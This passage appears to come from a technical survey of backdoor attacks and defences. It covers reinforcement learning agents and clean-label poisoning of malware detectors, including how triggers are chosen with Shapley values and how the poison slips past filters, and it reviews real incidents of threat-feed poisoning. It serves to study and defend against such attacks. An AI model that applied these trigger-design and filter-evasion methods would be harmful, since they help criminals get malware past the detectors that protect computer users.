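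Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues, skips the training and searches through the opponent's possible moves directly. From a given position it tries a move, simulates the agent's response and branches out from the result. Each move gets the value

Q(s, a) = r⁻ + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r⁻ is the negative of the agent's reward and a′ runs over the moves already tried from the next position. The formula takes the maximum, not the average, because a single harmful sequence is enough to expose a backdoor. A robot's moves are continuous, so the method can't list them all. It sometimes draws a new move at random, and otherwise draws one that lies closer to the best move so far than to any other it has tried.

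With up to 1,000 episodes per start, the tree search found a trigger from 99.7% of starts for humanoids and 94.6% for ants. PolicyCleanse found one from 60.9% of starts for humanoids and 59.5% for ants, while random moves found one from 3.0% and 58.6%. PolicyCleanse's trained opponent was therefore hardly better than random moves against ants, a comparison Guo and colleagues had not made. Chen and colleagues also tested agents that manage a simulated mobile phone network. When the backdoor responded only rarely to its trigger, the tree search succeeded from 73.5% of starts and PolicyCleanse from 12.1%. The tree search reported no triggers in clean agents, but its designers acknowledge that it can still miss a rare trigger, so finding nothing does not prove that an agent is clean.

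### Filtering what the agent sees

A defender can also try to remove the trigger from the observation without knowing what it is. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, run the suspect agent in an environment without triggers and record the states it meets. They compute the directions in which these states vary most, keep the most important ones as the columns of a matrix U, and replace every later observation s with its projection

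s′ = U Uᵀ s.

Suppose an observation has three numbers and the third is always 0 in clean play. The projection keeps the first two and resets the third to 0, so a trigger that sets the third number to 1 disappears before the agent sees it.

The method comes with a guarantee. Even when triggers are present, the filtered agent's expected return is within ε of the best possible, provided that the number of clean interactions is of the order of

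D / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² ),

where D is the number of values in an observation and γ the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this by 10,000. A typical Atari observation, four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, has 28,224 values. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, the expression comes to about 2.8 trillion, leaving constants aside, while experiments on these games use tens of thousands of clean states. The proof therefore offers little practical assurance for Atari agents, even if the filter works on them.

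The guarantee also assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the idea to programs that control mobile networks, adds three conditions: the agent must match an expert in normal states, its output must not change too abruptly with its input, and triggered observations must stay within a fixed average size. In that setting, the filter fully restored performance with as few as eight clean states.

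Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested the main assumption with an in-distribution trigger, which consists of things that belong in the environment, arranged in a way that almost never occurs by itself. Their trigger was a missing brick in Breakout. The filter restored the agent's score when the trigger was a white square in the corner but not when it was the missing brick, and keeping more or fewer directions hardly helped. The filter also took several days to run, longer than training the agent. Triggers based on an opponent's movements are likely to pose the same difficulty, since they consist of positions that the game can produce anyway.

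### Repairing the policy

Once a search has found a trigger, the defender can train the agent to withstand it. PolicyCleanse uses the simulator to replace each action in the agent's failed games with the one that leads to the highest later reward. The agent then learns to imitate a mixture of corrected and normal games. This takes about two hours and requires access to the weights. The repaired agents had win rates at least three percentage points higher than agents trained further on normal games alone. In a rerun by Chen and colleagues, the repair raised a humanoid's win rate against the trigger from 34.7% to 39.7%, still below a clean agent's 47.0%.

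SHINE, a defence from 2024, works against both patch triggers and triggers made of an opponent's moves. It records full episodes in an environment where the trigger may appear, identifies the steps and features that explain the agent's failures, and reconstructs the trigger from them. It then retrains the agent to behave normally when the trigger is present. BIRD, a related defence, also reconstructs the trigger and fine-tunes the agent, and it suppresses neurons that respond to the backdoor.

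Yu and colleagues compared these methods with their own, BehaviorGuard, which corrects the agent's actions during play. The table shows average scores in Breakout and win rates in You Shall Not Pass, where the trigger is an opponent's behaviour. The times cover preparation and 1,000 episodes of Atari play.

| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | You Shall Not Pass, no trigger | You Shall Not Pass, trigger | Time |
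| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 445 | 33 | 48.7% | 18.3% | 14 minutes |
| Subspace filter | 212 | 221 | not tested | not tested | 2.2 hours |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 44.1% | 43.6% | 1.3 hours |
| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 48.4% | 47.2% | 6.8 hours |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 51.0% | 47.8% | 35 minutes |

The subspace filter removed most of the trigger's effect but halved the agent's ordinary score. Chen and colleagues found a much smaller drop, from 22.9 to 21.5, in games cut off after 550 steps. Their figures may be unreliable, because the mean and standard deviation they report for this filter are exactly the same with and without the trigger, and so are those for BIRD.

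SHINE did best in Breakout, where retraining may have improved the agent's play as well as removing the backdoor. However, Chen and colleagues could not match SHINE's published performance, even though they used the official code and exchanged several emails with its first author.

SHINE also did less well against newer attacks. Yu and colleagues measured the share of the lost performance that a defence restores,

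(defended − triggered) / (clean − triggered),

where a value above 1 means that the defended agent does better than the undefended agent without a trigger. SHINE averaged 1.07 against older attacks but 0.72 against one that keeps its rewards within the normal range. BIRD fell from 0.88 to 0.64, while BehaviorGuard stayed above 1.

### Correcting actions during play

A defender who can't change the agent's weights can still override its actions, as Plan2Cleanse does by planning ahead. It compares each of the opponent's moves with the dangerous moves found in its earlier search. If a move is close to one of these, Plan2Cleanse runs 500 short simulations from the current position. In each one, it adds a little random noise to the agent's first few actions and then lets the agent continue on its own. The agent takes the first action from the simulation with the highest reward.

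This raised the humanoid's win rate against the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%, more than the clean agent's 47.0%. Part of the gain probably comes from planning itself, since a clean agent might also win more often if it could simulate its options. Testing a clean agent with the same planner would have shown how much. Ants reached only 31.3%, below the 40.3% after PolicyCleanse's repair. The planner intervenes only when it detects a trigger, so ordinary performance doesn't suffer. When it does intervene, each decision for a humanoid takes about 2,000 simulated steps. In the simpler mobile network, each correction took 26 milliseconds.

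BehaviorGuard watches the agent's behaviour and ignores the opponent's. In clean runs, the defender records the average probability μ_k that the agent gives to each action k, and its standard deviation σ_k. During play, the method computes the drift

D = ½ Σ ( (p_k − μ_k) / σ_k )²,

where p_k is the current probability of action k. Suppose there are four actions, each with an average probability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent suddenly gives one action a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the drift is ½(36 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 24. If every probability were one standard deviation from its average, the drift would be 2. A step counts as abnormal if its drift exceeds 95% of the values from clean runs. After five abnormal steps in a row, the method replaces the agent's action with a reference action half the time.

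The reference action is the most common action at the same step number in clean games, so it does not depend on the current screen. A fixed sequence of such actions seems unlikely to keep a ball in play, let alone raise the Breakout score above its normal level. Yu and colleagues attribute results above the clean level to "regularization effects" without further explanation.

In two-player games, the sign of a backdoor is instead that the agent's behaviour varies abnormally little, whereas a clean agent's varies a lot as it responds to its opponent. Yu and colleagues therefore added a measure of how fast the distribution of drift changes. Without it, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass recovered only to 34.0%. They report good results in three games with continuous actions, but they list extending the method to continuous actions as future work. The drift formula requires a fixed list of actions,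 so the results on opponents' triggers depend on an adaptation that the formula doesn't describe.

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, look for unfamiliar combinations of state and action. They record 20,000 episodes of the suspect agent in a clean environment and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its own uncertainty. In a simple version with one recorded step, the uncertainty about a new step at distance d is

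1 − exp(−d²),

which is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The model needs a complete episode, but a defender who wants to stop a bad action can't wait for the game to end. PolicyGuard therefore joins the current game so far to the later parts of many recorded games and averages the resulting uncertainties, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters.

A detector's result here is the chance that it scores a triggered step higher than a normal one, so 0.5 means guessing. For triggers based on an opponent's actions, PolicyGuard averaged 0.86, SHINE 0.80 and PolicyCleanse 0.72. On backdoors written as program code instead of learned by the network, PolicyCleanse fell to 0.50, while PolicyGuard averaged 0.88. For patch triggers, STRIP did better than PolicyGuard, at 0.90 against 0.86.

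These averages would still mean many false alarms. Against the Q-Incept attack in Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones. At that rate, a clean game of 200 steps would set off about 20 false alarms. Guo and Huang don't test what the agent should do after an alarm, so it is unclear how many games the method would save from the attack.

### Looking inside the network

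After showing that the subspace filter misses in-distribution triggers, Vyas and colleagues looked for signs of the trigger in the agent's neurons. They trained an agent to cross a small grid while avoiding squares of lava. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, and it made the agent walk into the lava. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent and a clean one both reached the goal about 95% of the time.

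One detector needs the network's weights and clean episodes, but no examples of the trigger. It uses the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes to find the range that contains the middle 96% of each neuron's values. It then counts how many activations fall outside these ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many. It flagged 92% of episodes with the trigger and 3% of those without, and it takes very little computation.

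These figures come from the best of nine versions of the detector, each tried with 80 alarm thresholds. The researchers could compare the versions only because they had episodes with the trigger, which a real defender would not have. Most versions separated triggered episodes from clean ones well, so the signal seems real, but a defender who had to set the threshold from clean episodes alone might do worse. The evidence also comes from only one backdoored agent, in one game with no opponent. The detector only raises an alarm, so another controller or a person would then have to take over.

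### Attackers who know the defence

Guo and colleagues designed an attack to evade PolicyCleanse, and it escaped detection in all four games they tried. However, the trigger became at least 19.6% less effective, and in three of the games the agent failed hardly more often than a clean one. They conclude that an attacker would have little reason to use it, although they accept that a better attack might avoid this loss.

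PolicyGuard held up better in a similar test on two games. At the usual poisoning rate of 20%, the attacker could not plant the backdoor. Above 40%, the trigger worked, but the agent played much worse when the trigger was absent, and PolicyGuard's uncertainty scores rose well above normal. Guo and Huang conclude that an attacker can't keep the backdoor effective, the agent competent and the trigger hidden at the same time. The test covers only one way of adapting the attack, so others might still work.

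Yu and colleagues leave attackers who know about the defence to future work. The main experiments on Plan2Cleanse vary the game, the type of trigger and how readily the backdoor responds, but none of the attackers adapts to the search. Both defences therefore achieved their high success rates against attackers who were not trying to evade them.

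## How can a malware detector be poisoned by someone who does not control the labels?

Most attacks on reinforcement learning agents require control of the training program, the simulator or the opponent. Someone attacking a commercial malware detector can usually only submit files to the services that supply its training data. Other companies' antivirus engines label those files, so the attacker can't submit malware and have it labelled harmless.

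Severi and colleagues poison files that really are harmless, so the attacker doesn't need to control the labels. The attacker adds a trigger to ordinary programs and submits them, and the engines correctly label them harmless. A company trains its detector on these files along with many others, and the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. Later the attacker puts the same trigger into malware. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2019), an earlier talk on this work, names VirusTotal and ReversingLabs as services through which the poisoned files could reach the training data.

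Poisoning a malware detector without controlling the labels is a clean-label attack. As with images, the detector may not learn the trigger easily, so the attacker has to choose it carefully. The trigger is a set of fixed values for a few of the detector's input features.

### Ranking features with Shapley values

Severi and colleagues use Shapley values to find features that strongly influence the detector. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are features and the result is the detector's score, where positive means malicious and negative means harmless.

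Suppose feature A alone would move the score by −2, feature B alone by −1, and both together by −5. If A comes first, it contributes −2 and B adds −3. If B comes first, it contributes −1 and A adds −4. Averaging over the two orders gives A a Shapley value of −3 and B a value of −2, which add up to −5. For a whole file, the values satisfy

log( p / (1 − p) ) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M,

where p is the detector's probability that the file is malicious, φ₀ is a constant and φ_j is the contribution of feature j. Going through every order would be impossible with thousands of features, so the researchers use SHAP, a set of tools that compute or approximate the values efficiently.

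The attacker then adds up each feature's contributions over all the files. The signed total shows which class the feature usually favours, and the total of the absolute values shows how much the feature matters in either direction. A feature that contributes +3 to half the files and −3 to the other half has a signed total of zero but a large absolute total.

### Rare values or common ones

An attacker can turn this ranking into a trigger in two ways. One is to put the poison where the training data are sparse. The attacker picks the features with the largest absolute totals and gives each one a value that hardly any file has. Few other files then resemble the poisoned ones, so the poison largely determines what the detector learns about that combination of values.

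A variant of this looks for values that the detector treats as neutral. It picks the value v with the lowest score

1/c_v + Σ |φ|,

where c_v is the number of files with that value and the sum runs over the contributions the value makes in those files. Severi and colleagues intend this to favour common values. But the sum grows with every file that has the value. If the average contribution is 0.01, a value found in ten files scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and one found in 10,000 files scores about 100. As printed, the formula therefore tends to pick fairly rare values too.

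Common values can form a rare combination when the attacker chooses each one separately. If each value occurred in one file in 20, independently of the others, only about two of 300,000 files would contain all four values in a given set. In the experiments, three or four features were enough to distinguish the trigger from every ordinary file.

The other approach is to imitate common harmless software. The attacker picks the feature that most strongly suggests a file is harmless, then a common value of that feature that also suggests this. They then keep only the files with that value and choose the next feature from those. Because each choice is limited to files that match all the earlier ones, the finished combination occurs in real programs. Hundreds or thousands of ordinary files shared a trigger built this way, even when it had as many as 32 features.

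### When the attacker can change any feature

Severi and colleagues ran their main tests on EMBER, a public dataset of 1.1 million Windows programs, each described by 2,351 features. The labelled training set has 300,000 harmless and 300,000 malicious files. They attacked a LightGBM detector, which combines 100 small decision trees, and EmberNN, a four-layer neural network.

They measured success by the percentage of triggered malware that the poisoned detector still caught, so lower is better for the attacker. They counted only malware that a clean detector had caught without the trigger, so the baseline is 100%. The table shows the average over five runs in which the attacker added 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training set.

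| Detector and trigger size | Rare values | Neutral values | Blended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM, 4 features | 30.9% | 40.3% | 54.3% |
| LightGBM, 8 features | 14.9% | 2.8% | 23.7% |
| LightGBM, 16 features | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| EmberNN, 16 features | 33.5% | 36.8% | 11.1% |
| EmberNN, 32 features | 12.1% | 20.4% | 5.1% |
| EmberNN, 128 features | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The neutral trigger, using eight of the 2,351 features, cut LightGBM's detection of triggered malware from 100% to under 3%. With a quarter as much poison, detection was 30.9%. The detector's owner would have noticed little, since accuracy on clean files stayed at 98.6% and the share of harmless files wrongly flagged rose only from 1.12% to about 1.16%.

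EmberNN was harder to attack, and more poison did not always strengthen the attack. With a neutral trigger of 16 features, 3,000 poisoned files cut detection to 21.0%, but 12,000 cut it only to 53.8%. Severi and colleagues note that trigger size mattered more than the amount of poison, but they don't explain why the attack was weaker with more poison.

With the blended trigger, the amount of poison made little difference to the attack on EmberNN. A trigger of 128 features left detection between 0.7% and 0.8% whether the attacker poisoned 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 files. The trigger alone may explain much of the low detection. Giving malware 128 typical traits of harmless software might also fool a clean network, which would make the attack closer to evasion than to a backdoor. The researchers tested clean detectors on harmless files with the trigger, but they report no such test on malware.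 The amount of poison clearly made a difference on LightGBM, at least with small triggers. With four blended features, detection fell from 63.3% to 40.2% as the number of poisoned files rose from 1,500 to 12,000.

The other two kinds of trigger are less open to this doubt. A clean EmberNN often classified almost all harmless files as malicious once they carried one of these triggers. The trigger alone therefore made a file look more malicious, and the poisoned network must have learned to associate it with harmless files. But if the engines that label the files work in a similar way to EmberNN, they might label the poison malicious, and the detector would then learn the opposite of what the attacker wants. The blended trigger avoids this problem, since it changed a clean network's accuracy on harmless files by only about 0.3 percentage points.

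### What a working file allows

These results assume that the attacker can set the features to any value. In real programs, the attacker's edits must leave harmless files harmless, so that they keep their label, and must not stop malware from working.

An attacker can't easily set most EMBER features to chosen values because they are produced by feature hashing. This technique uses a hash function to sort items found in a file, such as pieces of text, into a fixed number of groups, and records how many items land in each. It is hard to work backwards from a desired count to a set of items that would produce it. Severi and colleagues dropped all the hashed features, which left 35. Some of these depend on each other, because changing one part of a file can alter several at once. The researchers also removed the features affected by more than one other feature, which left 17 that their software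 could set in arbitrary Windows programs.

Other limits depend on the individual file. An attacker can make a program larger without breaking it but usually can't make it smaller, so a trigger that requires a certain file size can't be added to a program that is already larger. The researchers accepted that some files could not take the trigger, since they had plenty of others.

The table shows how these limits, and limits on what the attacker knows, affected LightGBM.

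| Features the attacker can set | What the attacker knows | Poisoning rate | Triggered malware detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, freely chosen | Model and training data | 1% | 2.8% |
| 16, freely chosen | Training data and a surrogate | 1% | about 18% |
| 17 editable ones | Model and training data | 1% | 55.8% |
| 17 editable ones | Training data and the model's answers to queries | 1% | 44.6% |
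| 17 editable ones, blended trigger | A fifth of the training data and a surrogate | 1% | about 89% |
| 17 editable ones, blended trigger | A fifth of the training data and a surrogate | 4% | about 60% |

Severi and colleagues write that restricting the attacker to 17 features slightly reduces the attack's effectiveness. The loss seems larger than that, since a neutral trigger with 16 freely chosen features cut detection to 0.02%. Which features the attacker can set evidently matters more than how many. Doubling the poison to 2% restored much of the lost effectiveness.

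The results also seem to vary considerably between tests. Severi and colleagues describe an attacker who can only query the model as slightly weaker than one who can look inside it, but in the table the query-only attacker does better. The 55.8% comes from their tests of defences, which may have used a different run.

Lack of knowledge hurt the attacker less than the limit on features. Even with only the 17 editable features, a surrogate with a different design produced triggers that worked on both detectors. Average detection was then 54.5% for LightGBM and 56.8% for EmberNN. With a free choice of features, an attacker with a fifth of the training data did only about four points worse than one with all of it. However, all these attackers know which features the victim's detector uses. Severi and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, though they argue that the structure of a program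 suggests many of the features.

### Do the altered programs still work?

To check whether real files still work after the changes, the researchers took 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and tried to add one trigger designed for LightGBM and another designed for EmberNN. They then ran each altered file for up to two minutes in a sandbox, a sealed environment that records what a program does and judges whether it is malicious.

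The LightGBM trigger could be added to 75 of the harmless programs, and all 75 still behaved harmlessly. It could be added to about 77 of the malicious ones, of which 47 (61%) remained malicious. With the EmberNN trigger, 44 of 67 altered malware files (66%) remained malicious. More than 90% of the files that could not take a trigger were already too large. The sandbox results may slightly overstate the damage, because seven of the 100 malware files had shown no malicious behaviour even before the researchers altered them.

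If 47% of the files in an attacker's random collection of malware can carry the trigger and still work, and the poisoned detector misses 44% of triggered malware, about 21% of the collection would both work and evade detection. This assumes that the two rates are unrelated. An attacker who writes their own malware can instead design it around the trigger from the start.

The researchers also scanned the altered harmless programs with two commercial antivirus products, ESET and Norton, and neither changed its verdict on any of them. This supports the assumption that the poisoned programs keep their correct label. However, services such as VirusTotal use dozens of engines, and some may rely more on machine learning than these two products did.

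### PDFs and Android apps

The attack also worked on two other file types, using blended triggers of 30 features. For PDFs, Severi and colleagues used a random forest detector and the Contagio dataset of 10,000 documents, each with 135 features. They had to exclude documents that their editing tool altered incorrectly. When poison made up 1.5% of the training data, the detector caught 21.1% of triggered malicious PDFs on average. Results varied a lot at lower poisoning rates, probably because the dataset was small and the pool of usable documents was even smaller.

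Android apps were more difficult because most have very few of the roughly 545,000 features recorded in the Drebin dataset, which makes it hard to find a useful pattern. The dataset contains 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps. The researchers picked out 991 informative features and trained a surrogate model on them to design the trigger. To keep the apps working, they only added to what an app declares about itself, without removing anything or changing the program code. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the victim's detector, a linear support vector machine, detected 42.9% of triggered malware, and its accuracy on clean apps fell by no more than 0.03 points.

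The GTA graph backdoor succeeded more often on Android apps, but its attacker controlled the encoder inside the detector. The attacker here only adds correctly labelled apps to the training data.

### Filtering out the poison

Severi and colleagues tested three filters for removing the poison before training. They assumed the defender knows that the trigger uses important features, so each filter used only the 32 most important ones.

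The first filter, inspired by activation clustering on images, groups similar files and removes some of them according to how tight their cluster is. The second, adapted from spectral signatures, removes the 15% of harmless files with the most unusual scores. The third, Isolation Forest, repeatedly picks a feature at random and divides the files at a random value of that feature. An unusual file ends up alone after fewer divisions than a typical one.

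The table shows how much triggered malware LightGBM caught after each filter. The number in brackets is how many of the 6,000 poisoned files the filter removed. All the triggers use the 17 editable features.

| Filter | Rare values | Neutral values | Blended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.4% | 55.8% | 83.2% |
| Clustering | 74.2% (3,825) | 70.6% (3,372) | 84.3% (1,607) |
| Spectral signatures | 71.2% (962) | 66.8% (961) | 79.3% (328) |
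| Isolation Forest | 99.2% (6,000) | 99.2% (6,000) | 83.7% (204) |

Isolation Forest removed every file poisoned with the neutral trigger, and the backdoor disappeared. It also removed 11,480 clean harmless files, about 4% of those in the training set, a loss that a company with plenty of data could probably tolerate.

Spectral signatures did little better than chance. Removing 15% of the files at random would remove about 900 of the 6,000 poisoned ones, and this filter removed 961. Clustering found more than half of the neutral poison but also discarded 31% of the clean harmless files. Detection still rose somewhat after both filters, but changes of this size may partly reflect the retraining. In a test on EmberNN with the blended trigger, spectral signatures removed only 904 poisoned files, again about as many as expected by chance, yet detection rose from 84.6% to 96.9%.

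None of the filters could pick out the blended poison. Isolation Forest removed 3.4% of it and 3.0% of the clean harmless files, and clustering removed clean files at a higher rate than poisoned ones. The poisoned files share their trigger with many real programs, so they are neither isolated nor in an unusual cluster.

But the blended trigger was also a weak backdoor, and the detector still caught 83.2% of the malware that carried it. Many ordinary files already have the same combination of values, which weakens the poison's effect on what the detector learns. An attacker can choose a neutral trigger, which gets 44% of malware past an unfiltered detector but less than 1% past a filtered one, or a blended trigger, which gets about 17% past either. On these figures, the blended trigger is the better choice only if the attacker thinks the chance that the defender uses Isolation Forest is at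 least 63%.

An attacker who can set more features can more easily make a trigger that is both ordinary and effective. With 16 freely chosen features, the blended trigger cut LightGBM's detection to 0.1%, about as low as the other triggers. Real programs are hard to edit, which limits the features an attacker can set and makes the attack harder to hide. More poison would also help, but submitting four times as many files is more likely to attract attention. Later attacks, including the selective backdoor in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), are designed to stay hidden in other ways.

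Isolation Forest also relies on the defender knowing which features to check. When Severi and colleagues applied it to all the features, it found about 1% of the poison in EMBER, 12.5% in the PDFs and none in the Android apps. An attacker might escape the filter by choosing slightly less important features, perhaps making the attack less effective, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Poison in real threat feeds

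Outsiders can get files into the data that antivirus companies use. When VirusTotal began, anyone could submit a suspicious file and get a report from several antivirus scanners, and the antivirus companies received new malware samples in return. The companies also see each other's verdicts and use them to improve their own systems, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*.

The closest case by name is "VirusTotal Poisoning", which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Someone had used a tool to produce many altered versions of a file from that family and uploaded them within a short time. The versions shared between 74% and 98% of their code and all had the same compilation time. Most would not run, but several companies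 began to classify them as the same ransomware.

MITRE records this as an incident in which the altered files poisoned the data that models use to recognise the family. The files led detectors to classify broken programs as ransomware. None of the steps MITRE lists involves a trigger or an attempt to get later malware past a detector, so as far as the record shows, this was not a backdoor. The evidence is also thin, because MITRE names neither the culprit nor any published report, and AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another database, repeats the same description without independent confirmation.

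An attack on Microsoft in 2013 is better documented. Jia and Batchelder (2013), who worked at the company, describe it in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*. On 6 March, someone sent in hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus companies use to recognise malware. Microsoft's automated systems classified the files as malware and produced detection rules that also matched legitimate programs. The next day, the company's antivirus software wrongly identified a printer installer and two other legitimate programs as malware, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers.

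The same two researchers give more detail in their slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013). The attacker submitted about 300 crafted files anonymously through VirusTotal, and many companies passed them on and flagged them. About 2,000 junk files followed from late April. Two of the crafted files reached the collection that AV-Test, an independent laboratory, used to compare antivirus products. Microsoft responded by monitoring its incoming data for anomalies and changing its sharing requirements so that companies would have to state where their samples came from.

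This attack used the same route as the one Severi and colleagues propose and also began with altered harmless files. But it caused the opposite mistake, making the software flag harmless programs as malicious, and it took effect immediately. It also targeted a system that wrote detection rules automatically, where a few hundred files were enough. A backdoor might need far more. Companies train on tens to hundreds of millions of files, so an attacker would need to submit roughly 100,000 to several million to reach the 1% share used in most of the EMBER tests.

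The incident also shows that outsiders can sometimes influence the labels, although Severi and colleagues treat this as impossible. This is partly because the engines don't work independently. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky said it had created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous, according to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. The article, a 2015 Reuters investigation, also reports allegations by two former employees that Kaspersky had secretly caused false alarms at rival companies for years. Kaspersky denied this, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the attack on Microsoft. The head of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test with slightly modified harmless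 files. Seven products flagged them at first, and about half of all products did a week later.

This kind of copying spreads false alarms, which are of little use to an attacker planting a backdoor, because the poisoned files need to keep their harmless label. Copying could even hurt the attack, since if one respected engine flagged a poisoned file as suspicious, others might follow, and the file would enter the training data labeled as malicious. By 2015, security executives were saying that companies had become less willing to accept each other's verdicts without checking.

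*Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018), a talk also from Microsoft, describes a later attack on the company with an aim closer to a backdoor's. Microsoft's detectors learn partly from telemetry, the reports that users' computers send back about the files they encounter. Attackers sent fake reports to build a good reputation for a digital certificate, which identifies the publisher of a program. According to the abstract, attackers who sent such reports were trying to make the classifier label certain malware as harmless.

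If this had worked, the certificate might have acted much like a trigger, because any malware signed with it could have looked trustworthy. The attackers had correctly guessed that the detectors relied on time, traffic and certificates. Microsoft noticed that its models were leaving an unusually large share of traffic from Windows 8 computers unclassified. It then added models that used other features to filter the fake reports out of its training data. Parikh and colleagues don't report any malware getting through by using the certificate.

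## Have malware backdoors become harder to spot, and can defenders remove them?

Newer backdoors get past the filter that caught the strongest triggers of the 2021 attack by Severi and colleagues. In that attack, an attacker who could edit only real files had to choose between a strong trigger that a filter could find and a hidden one that rarely worked. Later attackers have looked for ways to avoid that choice. Two defences now remove most of a backdoor's effect, but they make the detector flag more harmless programs.

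### A backdoor for one family

The 2021 trigger disguised any malware that carried it. *Jigsaw Puzzle* points out that malware authors have little reason to protect each other's work. Its trigger is meant to disguise only the attacker's own malware family, a group of similar programs, so that tests with other malware reveal as little as possible.

The attacker trains a local stand-in for the detector and looks for the trigger that minimises

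5·ℓ_own + ℓ_other + ℓ_harmless + λ·(size of the trigger),

where λ is a small constant. Each ℓ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants for files with the trigger: the attacker's own family should pass as harmless, other malware should still count as malicious, and harmless files should stay harmless. The method alternates between improving the trigger and retraining the model, as GTA and UGBA do on graphs.

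The attacker then submits only harmless apps with the trigger. The victim's detector can't learn from these apps how to treat other malware, so the attacker has to choose a trigger that works selectively. Suppose, for example, that a detector flags every file that scores above zero. The attacker's malware family scores 3, other malware scores 6, and the trigger subtracts 4. With the trigger, the attacker's family scores −1 and passes, while other malware scores 2 and is still flagged.

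The researchers tested the attack on 149,534 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 100 apps. The table shows how much malware carrying the trigger passed as harmless, for five of the ten families they tried.

| Protected family | Own family | Other malware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% |
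| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Airpush | 74.2% | 12.3% |

Performance on clean apps hardly changed. The trigger for Cussul was not very selective, because apps in that family look much like other malware. Airpush apps have so many suspicious features that a small trigger often can't outweigh them. Training the detector on two thirds of a family's apps with the correct label is an obvious countermeasure, but the trigger still worked at least 88.1% of the time in the three families tested.

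Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, rebuilt this attack to test a defence and ran a check that many backdoor studies omit. They showed triggered malware to a network trained without poison, and it missed only 0.01%, so the poison does cause the effect. By contrast, a clean network missed 70.2% of the Windows malware carrying the blended trigger from 2021, which imitates common harmless software, so much of that attack's success against neural networks comes from evasion rather than poisoning.

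The selective backdoor's designers tested it against four existing defences. The strongest was MNTD, which trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, MNTD scored 0.96 on an ordinary backdoor in the Android detector and 0.92 on the 2021 attack, but at most 0.56 on the selective backdoor. STRIP scored 0.80 on the ordinary backdoor and below 0.49 on the selective one. Activation clustering and Neural Cleanse also failed to detect the selective backdoor.

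The researchers mainly credit selectivity for this, but their own results cast some doubt on that explanation. The Cussul backdoor let through two thirds of other malware and still escaped MNTD. The selective attacks also used poisoning rates of 0.1% to 0.2%, compared with 4% in the test on the 2021 attack, which may explain part of the difference. In addition, MNTD had been trained on random, non-selective triggers. A defender could instead scan for a backdoor in each family separately, but an attacker could then split a family and give each part its own trigger.

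These results come from feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a detector takes as input. To make the trigger realistic, the researchers searched harmless apps for working code that would produce the required features. They found code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features, and adding it often changed other features too. With these limits and side effects included, the attack's success rate was 92.5% for Mobisec, 92.0% for Tencentprotect and 79.1% for Leadbolt, and MNTD still did little better than guessing.

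### Better values and better files

An attacker can also hide a trigger by choosing its values carefully. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (October 2026), Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues kept the trigger's features fixed and varied only their values. They attacked LightGBM detectors trained on 120,000 files from EMBER 2018 and 208,000 from the newer EMBER 2024, using the 17 and 19 features, respectively, that an attacker could plausibly edit. The poisoning rate was 1%.

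They also compared poisoning randomly chosen harmless files with poisoning harmless files whose features resemble malware. The table shows results for the malware-like files. "Caught" is the share of poisoned files that the Isolation Forest filter removed.

| Trigger values | EMBER 2018: success | EMBER 2018: caught | EMBER 2024: success | EMBER 2024: caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
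| Neutral | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Blended | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Neutral, and found together in real files | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| High but not extreme (95th percentile) | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |

The last three triggers are both effective and fairly well hidden, which no trigger limited to editable features achieved in 2021. Much of this improvement came from the choice of files. With randomly chosen files, no trigger succeeded more than 17.4% of the time on EMBER 2024. Harmless files that look like malware are hard to classify, so they make the detector rely on the trigger, just as Turner and colleagues' altered images made image classifiers rely on theirs.

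Utomo and colleagues worked only with feature vectors and did not edit any programs. Some results varied widely across the three runs, and the 79.3% in the table has a standard deviation of 19 points. The success rates are for detectors trained without the filter, so they don't show directly how much of each attack would survive it.

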